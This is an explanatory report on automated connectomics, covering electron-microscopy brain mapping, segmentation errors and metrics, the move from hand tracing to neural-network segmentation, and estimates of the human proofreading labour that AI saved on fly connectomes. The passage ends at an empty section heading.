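# Automated connectomics as a case study in how much AI speeds up scientific research

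## What is a connectome, and what does it take to make one?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. Connectomics is the field that makes and studies connectomes. Researchers published the first complete one, of a millimetre-long worm, in 1986, after tracing every nerve fibre by eye. Since the late 2010s, software has done most of the tracing and people have corrected its mistakes. Few fields used AI for their most laborious step so early, which makes connectomics a useful case for studying how much AI speeds up research.

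### Why the images have to be so fine

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals along branching fibres called dendrites. It sends its own signal out along another fibre, the axon, which usually branches too and can run a long way. One neuron passes its signal to the next at a synapse, where the sending cell releases a chemical across a narrow gap and the receiving cell responds to it. Jain and Lichtman (2026) explain in *From Pixels to Minds* that many neurons have thousands of partners, often far apart. To map a circuit, a person or a program has to follow each fibre over its whole length and record every synapse along it.

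According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), the gap in a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, and a whole synapse is 200 to 800. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, so five of the thinnest axons side by side would blur into one. Electron microscopes resolve far smaller things, and nearly all existing maps come from them, although a newer method swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its parts.

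Connectomics teams usually want voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels, that are 10 to 20 nanometres on a side, which puts two to five voxels across the thinnest axon. Smaller voxels help, but halving the edge length produces eight times as many. Even at 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 successive images, and anyone who loses track of it in one image may miss the rest of it.

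### From a brain to a map

The map of a male fruit fly's nervous system is a good example to follow through the stages. It covers the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date. The details below come from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) unless another source is cited.

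1. Fixing and staining. People do this by hand. Chemicals harden the tissue, and heavy metals such as osmium make the cell membranes visible to the microscope. The team dissected hundreds of five-day-old males, examined 44 nervous systems in detail with X-rays and kept one. The female fly brain behind an earlier map went into its chemical bath as long ago as 2013, according to The New York Times' *After a decade, scientists unveil fly brain in stunning detail*.

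2. Cutting. Machines cut, and people run the machines and inspect the pieces. The male fly's nervous system became 66 slabs, each 20 micrometres thick. Other projects cut the whole sample into sections of 30 to 100 nanometres before they take any pictures.

3. Electron microscopy. Machines do the work. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months, and after each picture an ion beam shaved another 8 nanometres off the slab to expose the next surface. The result was 160 trillion voxels.

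4. Alignment. Software shifts and warps the images so that a fibre leaving one of them enters the next in the right place. People step in at awkward spots: where the team had cut through the fly's neck, staff marked much of the cut surface by hand. Bad alignment is a leading cause of later tracing errors, as Zanichelli and colleagues note.

5. Segmentation. Software decides which image points belong to the same cell. It uses a neural network that has learned from examples people made. For the male fly it produced roughly 90 million segments, by the count of Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, in a nervous system with fewer than 170,000 neurons.

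6. Synapse detection. Software does this too. It found 46 million sending sites and 312 million receiving sites, because a sending site in a fly usually faces several receivers. Tests against hand-labelled cubes of tissue showed that about 82 percent of its detections were right and that it caught about 81 percent of the real synapses.

7. Proofreading. People find and correct the errors in the segmentation, with software to help them. They pull apart cells that the software wrongly joined, give yes-or-no verdicts on joins that the software proposes, and search for the place where a leftover fragment belongs. Twenty-nine proofreaders worked on the male fly over three years and put in an estimated 44 person-years. At 2,000 hours to the person-year, that is 88,000 hours.

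8. Naming cell types. People and software share this stage. Software groups neurons that have similar shapes and similar partners and matches them to earlier maps, and neuroanatomists review the groups. They settled on 11,691 types. The stage doubles as a check on the proofreading, since a badly reconstructed neuron fits no group.

9. Analysis. Scientists put questions to the map with the help of software. The male fly's team compared it with a female brain and found that neurons peculiar to one sex, or differently built in the two, make up 4.8 percent of the male's central brain.

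Software already does the middle of the process with almost no human help. Berg and colleagues call proofreading the most labour-intensive part of making a connectome, and it is needed only because segmentation makes mistakes.

### Split errors and merge errors

A split error leaves one neuron in two or more pieces. For example, if an axon becomes very thin at one point, the software may stop tracing it there. The far end then becomes a separate object that belongs to no known cell, and the map loses every connection the axon makes beyond that point.

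A merge error joins parts of different neurons. Suppose an axon carrying visual signals from the eye touches one carrying smell signals from the antenna, at a spot where the membrane between them stained poorly. The software joins them, and the map shows a single cell that sends both kinds of signal to the synaptic partners of both axons.

*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* calls the repair of merges "cleaning" and the repair of splits "extending".

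*Neural Reconstruction Integrity* proposes a score for the damage based on pairs of synapses on the same neuron. In a neuron with 30 synapses, a split that cuts off a twig with one synapse breaks 29 pairs, and a split into pieces with 10 and 20 synapses breaks 200. Merging the whole neuron with another that has 30 synapses creates 900 false pairs. Merges also generally take people more effort to correct, as Huang and colleagues report, so teams often set the software not to make doubtful joins and accept more splits.

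### How to tell whether a map is any good

Developers use ground truth, a set of reconstructions that people have verified, to train software and to count its errors. Ground truth is slow to make. For *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016), an early paper on the method that later segmented the male fly, people traced every object in a block of 560 by 560 by 250 voxels, about one two-millionth of the male fly's volume. Proofreaders' decisions on a real map can also serve as ground truth, and Huang and colleagues trained their software on them.

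The usual measure of segmentation accuracy is expected run length, the average distance one can follow a neuron before meeting an error. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) compares it to a machine's mean time between failures, with distance in place of time. Each correctly traced piece is weighted by its own length. If software splits a 1,000-micrometre neuron into pieces of 900 and 100 micrometres, the expected run length is 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 100, or 820 micrometres. Two equal pieces would give 500. A piece that contains a merge counts as zero, so a merge in the longer piece would reduce the expected run length from 820 to 10.

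That penalty can be too harsh. *AxonEM Dataset* (2021) points out that one misplaced point near a cell's boundary can wipe out a good axon's score, so its benchmark tolerates small overlaps. Even so, *Efficient Connectivity-Preserving Instance Segmentation with Supervoxel-Based Loss Function* (2025) describes a normalised form of the measure as the gold standard. In a typical use of the measure, *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks* (2018) reported 1.1 millimetres for the brain of a zebra finch. Treating such figures from different years as a trend can mislead, because image quality, computing power and the choice of tissue changed along with the software. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to draw a historical trendline for this reason.

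Run length describes the software's output, but the finished map needs a different measure because no team corrects every error. An orphan fragment is a piece of a neuron that nobody has attached to an identified cell. The male fly map still contains 84.6 million of them, most with very few synapses. Berg and colleagues tried to attach every fragment with 100 or more synaptic connections, but 5,329 of that size remain unattached.

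Connectivity completeness is the share of detected synapses whose sending and receiving sites both belong to identified neurons. For the male fly it is 40.1 percent. This is low almost entirely because only 42 percent of receiving sites belong to identified neurons, compared with 94 percent of sending sites. Both sites must belong to identified neurons for a synapse to count, so completeness is close to the product of the two shares, 0.94 × 0.42.

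A map that its makers call finished can therefore leave at least one partner unknown at six in ten synapses. Strong connections will still show up. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), which maps the female fly, mostly counts two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, and a pair that shares dozens will pass that threshold even when half of them are missing. Weak connections can fall below it. The labour needed also depends on how complete the map is meant to be, so a labour figure means little unless the map's completeness is reported with it.

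### How big the brains are

| Nervous system | Neurons | Best map so far |
|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | about 300 | complete, 1986 |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | about 3,000 | complete, 2023 |
| Adult fruit fly, brain | about 140,000 | complete, 2024 |
| Mouse, brain | about 70 million | about a cubic millimetre, with a small part proofread |
| Human, brain | about 86 billion | about a cubic millimetre, with very little proofread |

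The dates for the worm and the two flies come from *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that made the worm map. The male fly's count of 166,691 neurons is higher than the table's fly figure because it includes the nerve cord.

The adult fly's brain has nearly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, and the mouse's brain has about 500 times as many as the fly's. The human brain has more than a thousand times as many as the mouse's, and researchers have imaged about one millionth of it. The difficulty increases more than the neuron count does from flies to mammals, because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled and take more work to proofread.

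### Four meanings of "faster"

The claim that AI made connectomics faster may mean that a map takes fewer human hours. The labour saving is the hours people would need without the software divided by the hours they need with it to get the same result.

People who say AI has sped up connectomics may mean that a map costs less. Cost is only loosely tied to hours of work, because microscopes cost money whoever does the tracing and wages differ. Zanichelli and colleagues assume $10 an hour for outsourced proofreading, and a team that moves its proofreading to such a service cuts its costs without reducing the hours it takes.

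They may mean the calendar speedup, which is how many times faster the whole project is finished. With twice as many proofreaders, the male fly's team might have finished earlier with the same 44 person-years of work.

Or they may mean that scientists learn more quickly how brains work, which is the reason for making the maps at all.

The first map of the worm's connectome took a decade. In 2021, researchers completed eight worm maps after two years of work, which Jain and Lichtman call a forty-fold speedup. That figure is the increase in maps per year; the wait for a result fell only five-fold, from ten years to two. The original ambition was to tie the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour into one account, and they say this has proved elusive, forty years after the first map.

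Forecasters care about the difference because they want to know how soon science will produce results, but much of their evidence is about hours saved on particular tasks. This report therefore covers labour first, then cost, project length and discovery. Part of the gain may be lost at each step. One reason is Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If tracing takes 80 percent of a project's time and software makes it a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster, because the other 20 percent takes as long as before.

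## How did tracing neurons pass from people to software?

Tracing took most of the labour in the first connectome project, which mapped a worm's nervous system. Sydney Brenner, the biologist who started the project, planned to use a computer for much of the tracing, but the computers of the day were too small. His staff instead followed the worm's nerve fibres on paper with coloured pens, and about fifty years passed before software could do most of the tracing.

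### Pens on paper

Brenner chose the worm *C. elegans* in the 1960s because it was easy to breed and study genetically, and small enough for an electron microscope to cover its whole nervous system. In 1969 he took on John White, a new physics graduate who had taught himself electronics. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes the computer the group bought for him, a room-sized machine with 64 kilobytes of memory that read punched paper tape. The group had to write an operating system for it before starting on software for neurons. They also built a tablet and projected the images onto it one at a time, so that a person could trace the outline of each cell and the computer could stack the outlines into a solid shape. The system eventually worked, but never well enough to handle a whole worm. Even if it had, a person would still have had to recognise every cell by eye, which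 was the hardest part of the task.

Eileen Southgate, a technician who liked doing puzzles at home, took on much of the work instead. She printed the images on large sheets of glossy paper and wrote a small coloured number on every nerve fibre, keeping the same number and colour from print to print for as long as the fibre continued. When two differently numbered fibres met at a fork and turned out to be branches of one cell, someone had to wipe off one set of numbers with alcohol and replace it with the other. In *Worm tales*, White (2000) gives the technical staff most of the credit for the reconstruction. He writes that they were methodical and stuck to the job, while the scientists tended to work in bursts and then trail off.

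None of the image series covered a complete worm, so the group combined several partial ones. They could do this because the cells and connections matched closely wherever two series overlapped. The finished map recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Emmons counts 15 years from White's arrival to the manuscript, while Jain and Lichtman give a decade. In *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, Xu, Jarrell and colleagues (2013) estimate the labour at more than 12 person-years, equivalent to roughly one person working full time throughout the project. They thought the size of this effort discouraged anyone from trying another complete map.

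### Points on a screen

The next improvement was skeleton tracing, in which the annotator clicks a point in the middle of a fibre's cross-section in each successive image, and software connects the points into a branching line. A skeleton leaves out the fibre's thickness but keeps its branches, which is enough for a wiring diagram once the annotator has marked the synapses along it. According to *Methods for Mapping Neuronal Activity to Synaptic Connectivity*, skeletons are orders of magnitude faster to make than full outlines.

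Xu and colleagues wrote a program of this kind for the worm. It shows three successive images side by side, and one click both marks a fibre and links it to the same fibre in the neighbouring image. An annotator could enter 1,000 points an hour in clear images, but only about 600 in the nerve ring, the closest thing the worm has to a brain, where many fibres run almost parallel to the cut and are hard to follow. That region needed 60,000 points, or around 100 hours of work. One person also retraced the wiring of the worm's rear end in 131 hours, a job that had once taken an entire PhD. Xu and colleagues estimate that the program made the work at least ten times faster. It did so by removing the prints, pens and rewriting, while people still did all the recognising.

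Human tracers make mistakes and disagree about what they see. When two of Xu's annotators independently recorded synapses from the same set of 119, they agreed completely on 41 percent, and 14 percent appeared in only one person's list. Following fibres was much easier than judging synapses, provided the images were good. Laboratories could catch slips of attention by having several people trace the same fibre, though this multiplied the labour. For *Large-volume en-bloc staining for electron microscopy-based connectomics*, seven annotators started from the same 116 points in a block of tissue, and a program calculated how far they agreed and how accurate a given number of tracers would be. For *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, three teams separately traced part of one fly neuron. Their results were almost identical, and the only input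 that any team missed was a weak one.

Skeleton tracing continued after automatic segmentation arrived. More than 30 professional annotators used it to map the smell centre of a young zebrafish, and the researchers involved still considered it the cheaper choice for projects of up to a few thousand neurons. Larger projects needed other people or software to recognise the cells.

### The first networks, and a game

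In 2006 the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung turned his laboratory towards connectomics and began applying convolutional networks, which he had encountered at Bell Labs in the 1990s. A convolutional network passes layers of small filters over an image, and training adjusts the filters until the output matches examples that people have labelled. Around 2007 Viren Jain, Seung and their colleagues trained one to mark the boundaries between neurons. If a network marked every boundary correctly, tracing the neurons would be trivial, because each enclosed region would be one cell.

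Boundaries are hard to mark, though, because cells are full of internal membranes that look much like the outer one, the stain sometimes fades, and the fibres are thin and tightly packed. The 2007 network had only 34,041 adjustable parameters, yet it beat older image-processing methods. By 2019 a leading network for the same task had about 84 million, according to a 2019 review by Lee, Turner and colleagues, *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images*.

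Researchers also changed what the networks predict. Most now predict affinities, which are scores for how likely two neighbouring voxels are to belong to the same cell. Affinities help when each section is much thicker than a pixel is wide, because two cells can then touch across adjacent sections with no boundary voxel between them. A low affinity between the touching voxels can still keep the cells separate.

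The early networks made too many errors to work alone, so Seung's group asked volunteers to make the remaining judgements. In EyeWire, an online game that opened in 2012, software had already cut images of a mouse retina into small pieces. Each player received a cube of tissue containing part of a neuron and clicked on the pieces that continued it, and the game compared the answers of several players. More than 100,000 people took part, and their work helped researchers find a new type of retinal cell, according to the Simons Foundation's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Map the Brain’s Wiring*. People now had to decide only which pieces belonged together, instead of following a fibre through every image. Software soon took over much of that step too.

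### Cut small, then join

The method that became standard has three steps. An artificial neural network estimates where the boundaries between cells lie, a second program cuts the volume into pieces that are deliberately too small, and a third joins the pieces that seem to belong to the same cell.

Software cuts cells into fragments before reassembling them because a boundary map always has a few holes. Suppose 1,000 voxel pairs cross the membrane between two touching cells. The network correctly gives 995 of the pairs an affinity of 0.05 but gives the other five 0.9, because the stain was weak there. A program that simply connected every pair scoring above 0.5 would merge the two neurons through those five pairs. The average affinity over the whole membrane is only 0.054, which is far too low to justify joining the cells.

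Before the software can average over a whole border, it has to divide the image into pieces. It usually does this with a watershed algorithm, which treats the boundary map as a landscape where membranes are ridges and the insides of cells are valleys. Each valley fills with water until it meets the next, and the resulting pieces are called supervoxels. The joining step, or agglomeration, then scores every pair of touching pieces, for example by the average affinity across their shared border. It joins the pair whose border looks least like a membrane, recalculates the scores and repeats until no pair scores above a chosen threshold. Other versions train a second network to do the scoring, but Lee and colleagues wrote in a 2019 review that the simple procedure is surprisingly accurate when the boundary map is good.

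The threshold controls which kind of mistake the software makes. At a high threshold, the software joins only the most certain pairs, which leaves many split errors. Lowering it removes the splits but starts to fuse pieces of different neurons, and no setting gets rid of both errors. For example, an axon might narrow to a faintly stained neck where its two halves meet with an average affinity of 0.40, while elsewhere in the volume two unrelated axons touch along a badly stained membrane that averages 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the real axon broken, and a threshold of 0.35 repairs it but also creates a merge error. A threshold between 0.40 and 0.45 is worst because it leaves the real axon broken and joins the unrelated ones.

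A better network moves the scores of true and false borders further apart, so fewer pairs fall where the scores overlap. As long as some do, teams have to choose which kind of error to accept, and they usually prefer splits because splits are easier to repair than mergers.

### Beating the human score

By 2017 this recipe had beaten the estimate of human accuracy in SNEMI3D, a public competition in which entrants trained software on one labelled block of brain tissue and submitted a segmentation of another. The organisers scored the entries by Rand error, which combines the share of voxel pairs in the software's objects that really belong together with the share of true pairs that the software kept together. Zero is a perfect score. The organisers based their estimate of human accuracy on how much two people disagreed. For years no entry had beaten it, so the result sounded decisive.

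Lee, Zung and colleagues (2017), in *Superhuman Accuracy on the SNEMI3D Connectomics Challenge*, reported an error of 0.026, compared with 0.060 for people. The best previous entry's error was almost equal to the human one. Their network was less than a tenth the size of its closest rivals, but it worked almost entirely in three dimensions, while the others mostly analysed flat images.

Two changes to the training also helped. The team shifted some training images sideways, blanked out others and blurred a few, so that the network would learn to cope with the faults of real microscopes. They also trained it to predict affinities between voxels up to 27 apart, which forced it to learn about the shapes of whole fibres. The winning score came from averaging the network's results on 16 flipped and rotated copies of the block. A single pass followed by the joining step scored 0.033, still much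 better than the human score.

Lee and colleagues warned readers against taking the title at face value. A human expert could still easily find mistakes in their segmentation by rotating the objects in 3D, though this was much harder from the flat images alone. They considered human accuracy ill-defined, since people differ widely in skill and in the tools they use. Seung acknowledged to the Simons Foundation that one could question how the organisers had made the ground truth. Lee and colleagues concluded that the challenge had become obsolete, and that it would be a mistake to call segmentation solved.

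They were right, in large part because the test block was so small. It measured about 6 by 6 by 3 micrometres, or one nine-millionth of a cubic millimetre, and many fibres cross a block that size within a few micrometres. Software that makes one mistake every 100 micrometres would trace most of those fibres perfectly but make about fifty mistakes along an axon five millimetres long.

Merge errors get worse with scale in a different way. A merge in a tiny block joins two short stubs, but in a large volume it joins two whole neurons, either of which may be wrongly joined to others elsewhere. If merges occur at random and neurons average more than one false partner each, a large share of the cells can end up in a single useless object.

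Rand error also gives more weight to larger objects. The number of voxel pairs in an object grows with the square of its size, so an axon with a tenth as many voxels as a dendrite contributes a hundredth as many pairs. Software can lose the axon with little effect on its score, although the wiring diagram loses all the axon's synapses. *Cross-Classification Clustering* (2018) repeats a criticism by Plaza and colleagues that small benchmarks hide "catastrophic errors" and that measures such as Rand error give too little weight to neurons' shapes and connections. Its developers therefore tested their method on three further datasets, including one where they scored the synaptic connections.

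The 2019 review calls poor handling of image faults the main weakness of AI compared with human tracers, and notes that the SNEMI3D images were unusually clean. In the images of the female fly's brain, 0.17 percent of sections were missing. At that rate, a stack of 100 images, the depth of the SNEMI3D block, usually has none missing, while a stack of 10,000 is missing about 17. Another fly dataset was missing more than 7 percent of its sections. A fibre is usually easy to follow across one missing section, but after several in a row people lose track of it too.

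The same review shows one neuron from outside the benchmark, which Seung's group had reconstructed by using this kind of recipe on a larger block of mouse visual cortex, 200 micrometres long. The reconstruction is largely correct, but the reviewers readily found four split errors and six merge errors in that one cell. Six of the ten were related to faults in the images.

### Growing one neuron at a time

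In 2015 Google began experimenting with flood-filling networks, which learn to produce the finished object directly, one neuron at a time, instead of drawing boundaries first. Its engineers objected that the standard method trains the boundary network without taking the later steps into account. A five-voxel hole in a membrane barely affects the network's training score, but it can cause the software to merge two neurons when it groups voxels. The details below are from the 2016 paper *Flood-Filling Networks*.

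1. Choose a seed. A simple filter finds likely edges in the images, and the software picks points as far from any edge as possible, so that it starts well inside a cell.

2. Fill in the neighbourhood. The network receives a small window of the image around the seed, 33 by 33 by 17 voxels, which is about a third of a micrometre on each side. It also receives a mask of the same size, a map of how probable it is that each voxel belongs to the chosen object. At the start, only the seed voxel has a high value. The network returns a new mask that covers as much of the object as lies within the window.

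3. Move. The software saves the mask on a larger canvas and checks points a short step away in each direction, 80 nanometres in this version. Wherever the mask gives a probability of at least 0.9 that the point belongs to the object, it adds that point to a queue of places to visit.

4. Repeat with the earlier output as input. At the next place, the network receives the new piece of image together with everything it has already filled in there. Several fibres may run through the window, and the mask marks the one to extend. The network revises the mask, the software adds more places to the queue, and the object grows along every branch.

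5. Stop when the queue is empty. Voxels with a probability of 0.9 or more become the finished segment, and the software goes on to another seed.

The developers trained the network on 33 small blocks that people had labelled by hand. They let the window move during training too, so the network learned to extend its own partial and imperfect masks. When they ran it on new tissue, they added a rule to discourage merges. After the first pass, once a voxel's probability has fallen below 0.5, later passes can lower it but not raise it. A doubtful spot therefore tends to stay outside the object, which leads to more splits.

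The process needs a great deal of computing because it is sequential. Following a fibre for a millimetre in 80-nanometre steps takes 12,500 moves, and the network runs at each one. The windows overlap heavily, so the network processes a voxel deep inside a thick dendrite about seventy times. A boundary network needs far fewer passes over the same tissue.

In 2018, *High-precision automated reconstruction of neurons with flood-filling networks* reported a run length of 1.1 millimetres in a test on a piece of zebra finch brain about a tenth of a millimetre on each side. This was about ten times what earlier methods achieved on the same images, so better microscopy cannot explain the improvement. However, the software used more computing power than the earlier methods did, and the paper acknowledges that the increase was substantial.

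This was a more demanding test than SNEMI3D because its fibres totalled 97 millimetres. The software made four merge errors over that length, or one every 24 millimetres. That is very good for a small sample, but a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains several kilometres of axon. At the same rate, the software would make about 41,000 merge errors per kilometre. According to Google's own account, people still had to fix the remaining errors, though the effort was small.

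### What recent projects use

Both methods are several years old and still in use in improved forms. Which one a project uses seems to depend at least as much on who is working together as on the kind of tissue. Google and its partners used flood-filling networks for the male fly. Seung's group at Princeton used boundary networks followed by joining to segment the female fly's brain and the cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex.

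*Automated synapse-level reconstruction of neural circuits in the larval zebrafish brain* also used a flood-filling network to segment the brain of a young zebrafish. Segmenting a brain still leaves its connectome far from finished. Although the software processed the entire image set, the researchers then reconstructed only a network of 208 neurons that process visual motion and the 407 partners of two other cells.

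The method also works with light microscopes. For *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, researchers swelled a piece of mouse hippocampus in gel, imaged it and trained a flood-filling network on the result. They made their ground truth in rounds, in which the software segmented the images, people corrected its splits and merges, and the network was trained again. They did not have to label voxels by hand, as people had for the earlier training blocks.

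Some laboratories have tried to avoid errors by taking better images. The ion-beam microscopes behind the male fly map are slow and expensive, but they produce images with small, even voxels and few defects. The 2019 review by Lee and colleagues reports that Janelia, the research campus that built the map, judged this the cheapest route overall because it would leave people less to correct. Cheaper methods that slice the tissue first depend more on software that can handle damage. Newer tools such as Google's PATHFINDER focus on joining and checking the pieces left by segmentation.

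The volunteers' job has changed along with the software. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes how FlyWire, the project behind the female fly map, invited the 100 top EyeWire players to help. These players, who had once assembled neurons from small pieces, now corrected neurons that software had put together. *Eyewire II*, a new map of the mouse retina, works the same way, and people have so far corrected more than 25,000 of its cells.

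## How much human labour did automation save?

People spent about 33 person-years correcting the software's map of the female fly's brain. How much labour the software saved depends on how people would have made the map without it. If they had outlined every cell by hand in every image, they might have needed 1,500 times as much labour. With the quickest method of hand tracing, they would have needed roughly 10 to 50 times as much.

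### Where the 33 person-years come from

The hours spent on a project like FlyWire are hard to count. Its proofreaders included university staff in Princeton and Cambridge, contractors from two outsourcing firms, scientists from more than 50 laboratories and a group of online gamers. Many of the scientists were studying the neurons while correcting them. Dorkenwald and colleagues therefore estimated the labour from the log of edits, where an edit is one correction that joins two pieces or cuts one in two. The map took 3,013,513 edits at an average of 79 seconds each, which makes 66,130 hours, or 33.1 person-years. That is an average of about 22 edits and 28 minutes for each of the 139,255 neurons.

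The team calls this a rough estimate, and it could be wrong in either direction. The 79 seconds comes from 29,135 timed tasks. A whole cell usually needed many edits, while a smaller leftover piece needed between one and five, each of which took much longer. The team gave the two speeds equal weight because the numbers of tasks were similar. But whole cells account for far more of the edits, so the quicker speed should count for more. If, for illustration, a whole cell needed 20 edits of 60 seconds and a small piece needed 3 edits of 98 seconds, the equal-weight average would be 79 seconds, but the average over all the edits would be 65 seconds, which would reduce the total to 27 person-years.

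The calculation behind the 33 person-years counts only edits, so it leaves out other work. Professional proofreaders each practised on an average of more than 200 cells before they could edit the real map. Scientists also named cell types, and engineers built the software. Princeton Engineering's *Mapping an entire (fly) brain* describes the 33 person-years as covering annotation too, but the calculation doesn't include it.

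Published times for correcting a single neuron vary widely. *FlyWire* (Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test that timed the first round of corrections on 49 neurons, mostly from regions that process sound and touch. The median was 90 minutes and the mean was 135. The Transmitter's *Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed, with help from citizen scientists* gives 19 minutes, a figure from the project's later methods paper.

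The 19 minutes may well be consistent with the mean of 28 minutes that the project total implies. If the 19 minutes is a median, the mean would be higher, because a few neurons with many errors pull it up. In the 2020 test the mean was 1.5 times the median, and the same ratio here would give a mean of 28.5 minutes.

The average labour per neuron also depends on the mix of neurons. According to *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, 100 people built an early pool of 27,706 FlyWire neurons with 1,366,543 edits. That is 49 edits per neuron, or about 65 minutes at the project's average speed. If the final total includes those edits, the other 111,549 neurons needed only about 15 each, or 19 minutes. Laboratories had started with the neurons they wanted to study, and many of the later ones were short cells in the optic lobes,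 the parts of the brain that process vision. Optic lobe neurons average 0.69 millimetres of fibre, compared with 2.13 millimetres for neurons in the central brain.

### What the same map would take by hand

Sebastian Seung, who led FlyWire with Mala Murthy, told Princeton Engineering that the project would have taken almost 50,000 person-years without AI. Dividing that by 33 person-years gives a labour saving of about 1,500-fold. Seung didn't explain there how he calculated the figure, but it implies 718 hours per neuron, or more than four months of full-time work.

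A rough calculation suggests that the estimate of 50,000 person-years assumes people would outline every cell in every image. The identified neurons contain about 149 metres of fibre, and the images are 40 nanometres apart. A fibre running at a random angle crosses, on average, half as many images as one running straight through the stack, so the neurons appear in the images about 1.9 billion times. The estimate therefore allows a little over three minutes for each appearance. That is far more than it takes to click a point in the middle of a fibre, and long even for drawing round it. The estimate may also include time for checking, or for the many loose twigs that FlyWire's proofreaders left alone.

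Scientists could make a wiring diagram without drawing the outlines of neurons. When FlyWire started, other laboratories were already tracing neurons by hand in the same set of images. For *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers*, tracers recorded only each neuron's branching skeleton and the positions of its synapses. One figure in circulation for tracing a fly neuron by hand is about 11.2 hours. At that rate, 139,255 neurons would take 1.56 million hours, or 780 person-years, which implies that automation cut labour by a factor of about 24.

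The 11.2 hours is best treated as an assumption, but it is about the right size. The worm annotators in Xu and colleagues' study marked 600 to 1,000 points an hour. At that pace, with one point for each appearance of a fibre, the average fly neuron would take 13 to 22 hours. The whole brain would take 930 to 1,550 person-years, 28 to 47 times the labour FlyWire needed.

The saving could also be less than 24-fold. The 11.2 hours may describe a typical neuron of the central brain, where the average neuron is twice as long as the average FlyWire neuron. In that case, the average FlyWire neuron would take half as long to trace, which lowers the hand-traced total to about 390 person-years and the saving to 12-fold.

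Another baseline is the original worm map, which took 12 person-years for about 300 neurons, or 80 hours per neuron, even though the worm's neurons are tiny and simple. The table lists the baselines together.

| How people would have made the map | Hours per neuron | Person-years | Labour saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seung's figure, probably full outlines | 718 | 50,000 | 1,500 |
| Paper and pens, at the worm project's pace | 80 | 5,600 | 170 |
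| Skeletons, one click in every image | 13–22 | 930–1,550 | 28–47 |
| Skeletons at 11.2 hours per neuron | 11.2 | 780 | 24 |
| Skeletons, if 11.2 hours is for a central neuron | 5.6 | 390 | 12 |

Seung's estimate and the 780 person-years differ by a factor of about 60 because they cover different tasks. Seung's is probably for reproducing by hand what the software made, including the full three-dimensional shape of every cell. The skeleton estimates are for finding out which neurons connect to which, using the best manual method then available. A forecaster who wants to know how much AI helped scientists should use the skeleton estimates, since nobody would have chosen to outline 139,255 neurons by hand.

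Even 780 person-years is more than anyone was likely to spend. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* quotes Seung as saying that reconstructing the entire wiring diagram manually would not have been possible. Without the software, scientists would probably have kept tracing the circuits they cared about and left the rest of the brain unmapped. The 24-fold saving is therefore a good measure of how much less labour each neuron took, but a poor measure of how many hours neuroscientists saved.

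### A head-to-head test

In 2019, researchers compared hand tracing with assisted tracing on the same fly images. The assisted tracers linked fragments of each neuron that a flood-filling network had already produced. Most of the cells were Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the fly's memory centre, with 545 traced by hand and 601 assembled from fragments. Assisted tracers worked 5.4 times faster per micrometre of fibre. On neurons in two other regions, where tracers needed only enough of each cell to identify its type, they worked 11.6 times faster.

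These savings are smaller than a factor of 24, but they are better evidence because the comparison used the same images and the same kind of cell. They also reflect an early version of the technique. FlyWire's proofreaders started from more complete neurons and edited them in three dimensions.

Neither number separates out the labour of marking synapses. A separate program detected FlyWire's synapses, 54.5 million of which connect its identified neurons. If a person took ten seconds to find and mark each of these, the work would take 76 person-years, more than twice as long as all the proofreading. The saving from automatic synapse detection is large, whether or not the 11.2 hours already includes some of that work.

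### Three fly maps compared

Before FlyWire, the largest map of an adult fly's brain was the hemibrain, which covers part of the central brain. Researchers at Janelia released it in 2020. The later map of the male fly is the largest of the three.

| Map | Neurons | Person-years of proofreading | Hours per neuron | Sending sites attached | Receiving sites attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | about 25,000 | 50 | 4.0 | similar to FlyWire | similar to FlyWire |
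| FlyWire, 2024 | 139,255 | 33 | 0.47 | 93.7% | 44.7% |
| Male fly, 2025 | 166,691 | 44 | 0.53 | 94% | 42% |

Proofreading hours per neuron fell more than eightfold from the hemibrain to FlyWire, partly because the two maps contain different neurons. More than half of FlyWire's neurons lie entirely in the optic lobes, which the hemibrain mostly leaves out. If the hemibrain's neurons had the central brain's average length, its proofreaders spent about 1,900 hours on each metre of fibre, compared with 440 for FlyWire, which is roughly a fourfold fall. The real fall may be larger, because many neurons are cut short at the edges of the hemibrain and its total length of fibre is therefore smaller than this assumes.

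Proofreaders spent about 10 percent more time per neuron on the male fly's map than on FlyWire's, despite having cleaner images. Teams estimate these totals too roughly for that difference to mean much. The comparison is also uneven because neurons that run between the brain and the nerve cord are whole in the male fly's map, whereas FlyWire's images cut them off at the neck. Even so, hours per neuron stayed about level between the two maps after an earlier steep fall.

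### Did people get the same map for less work?

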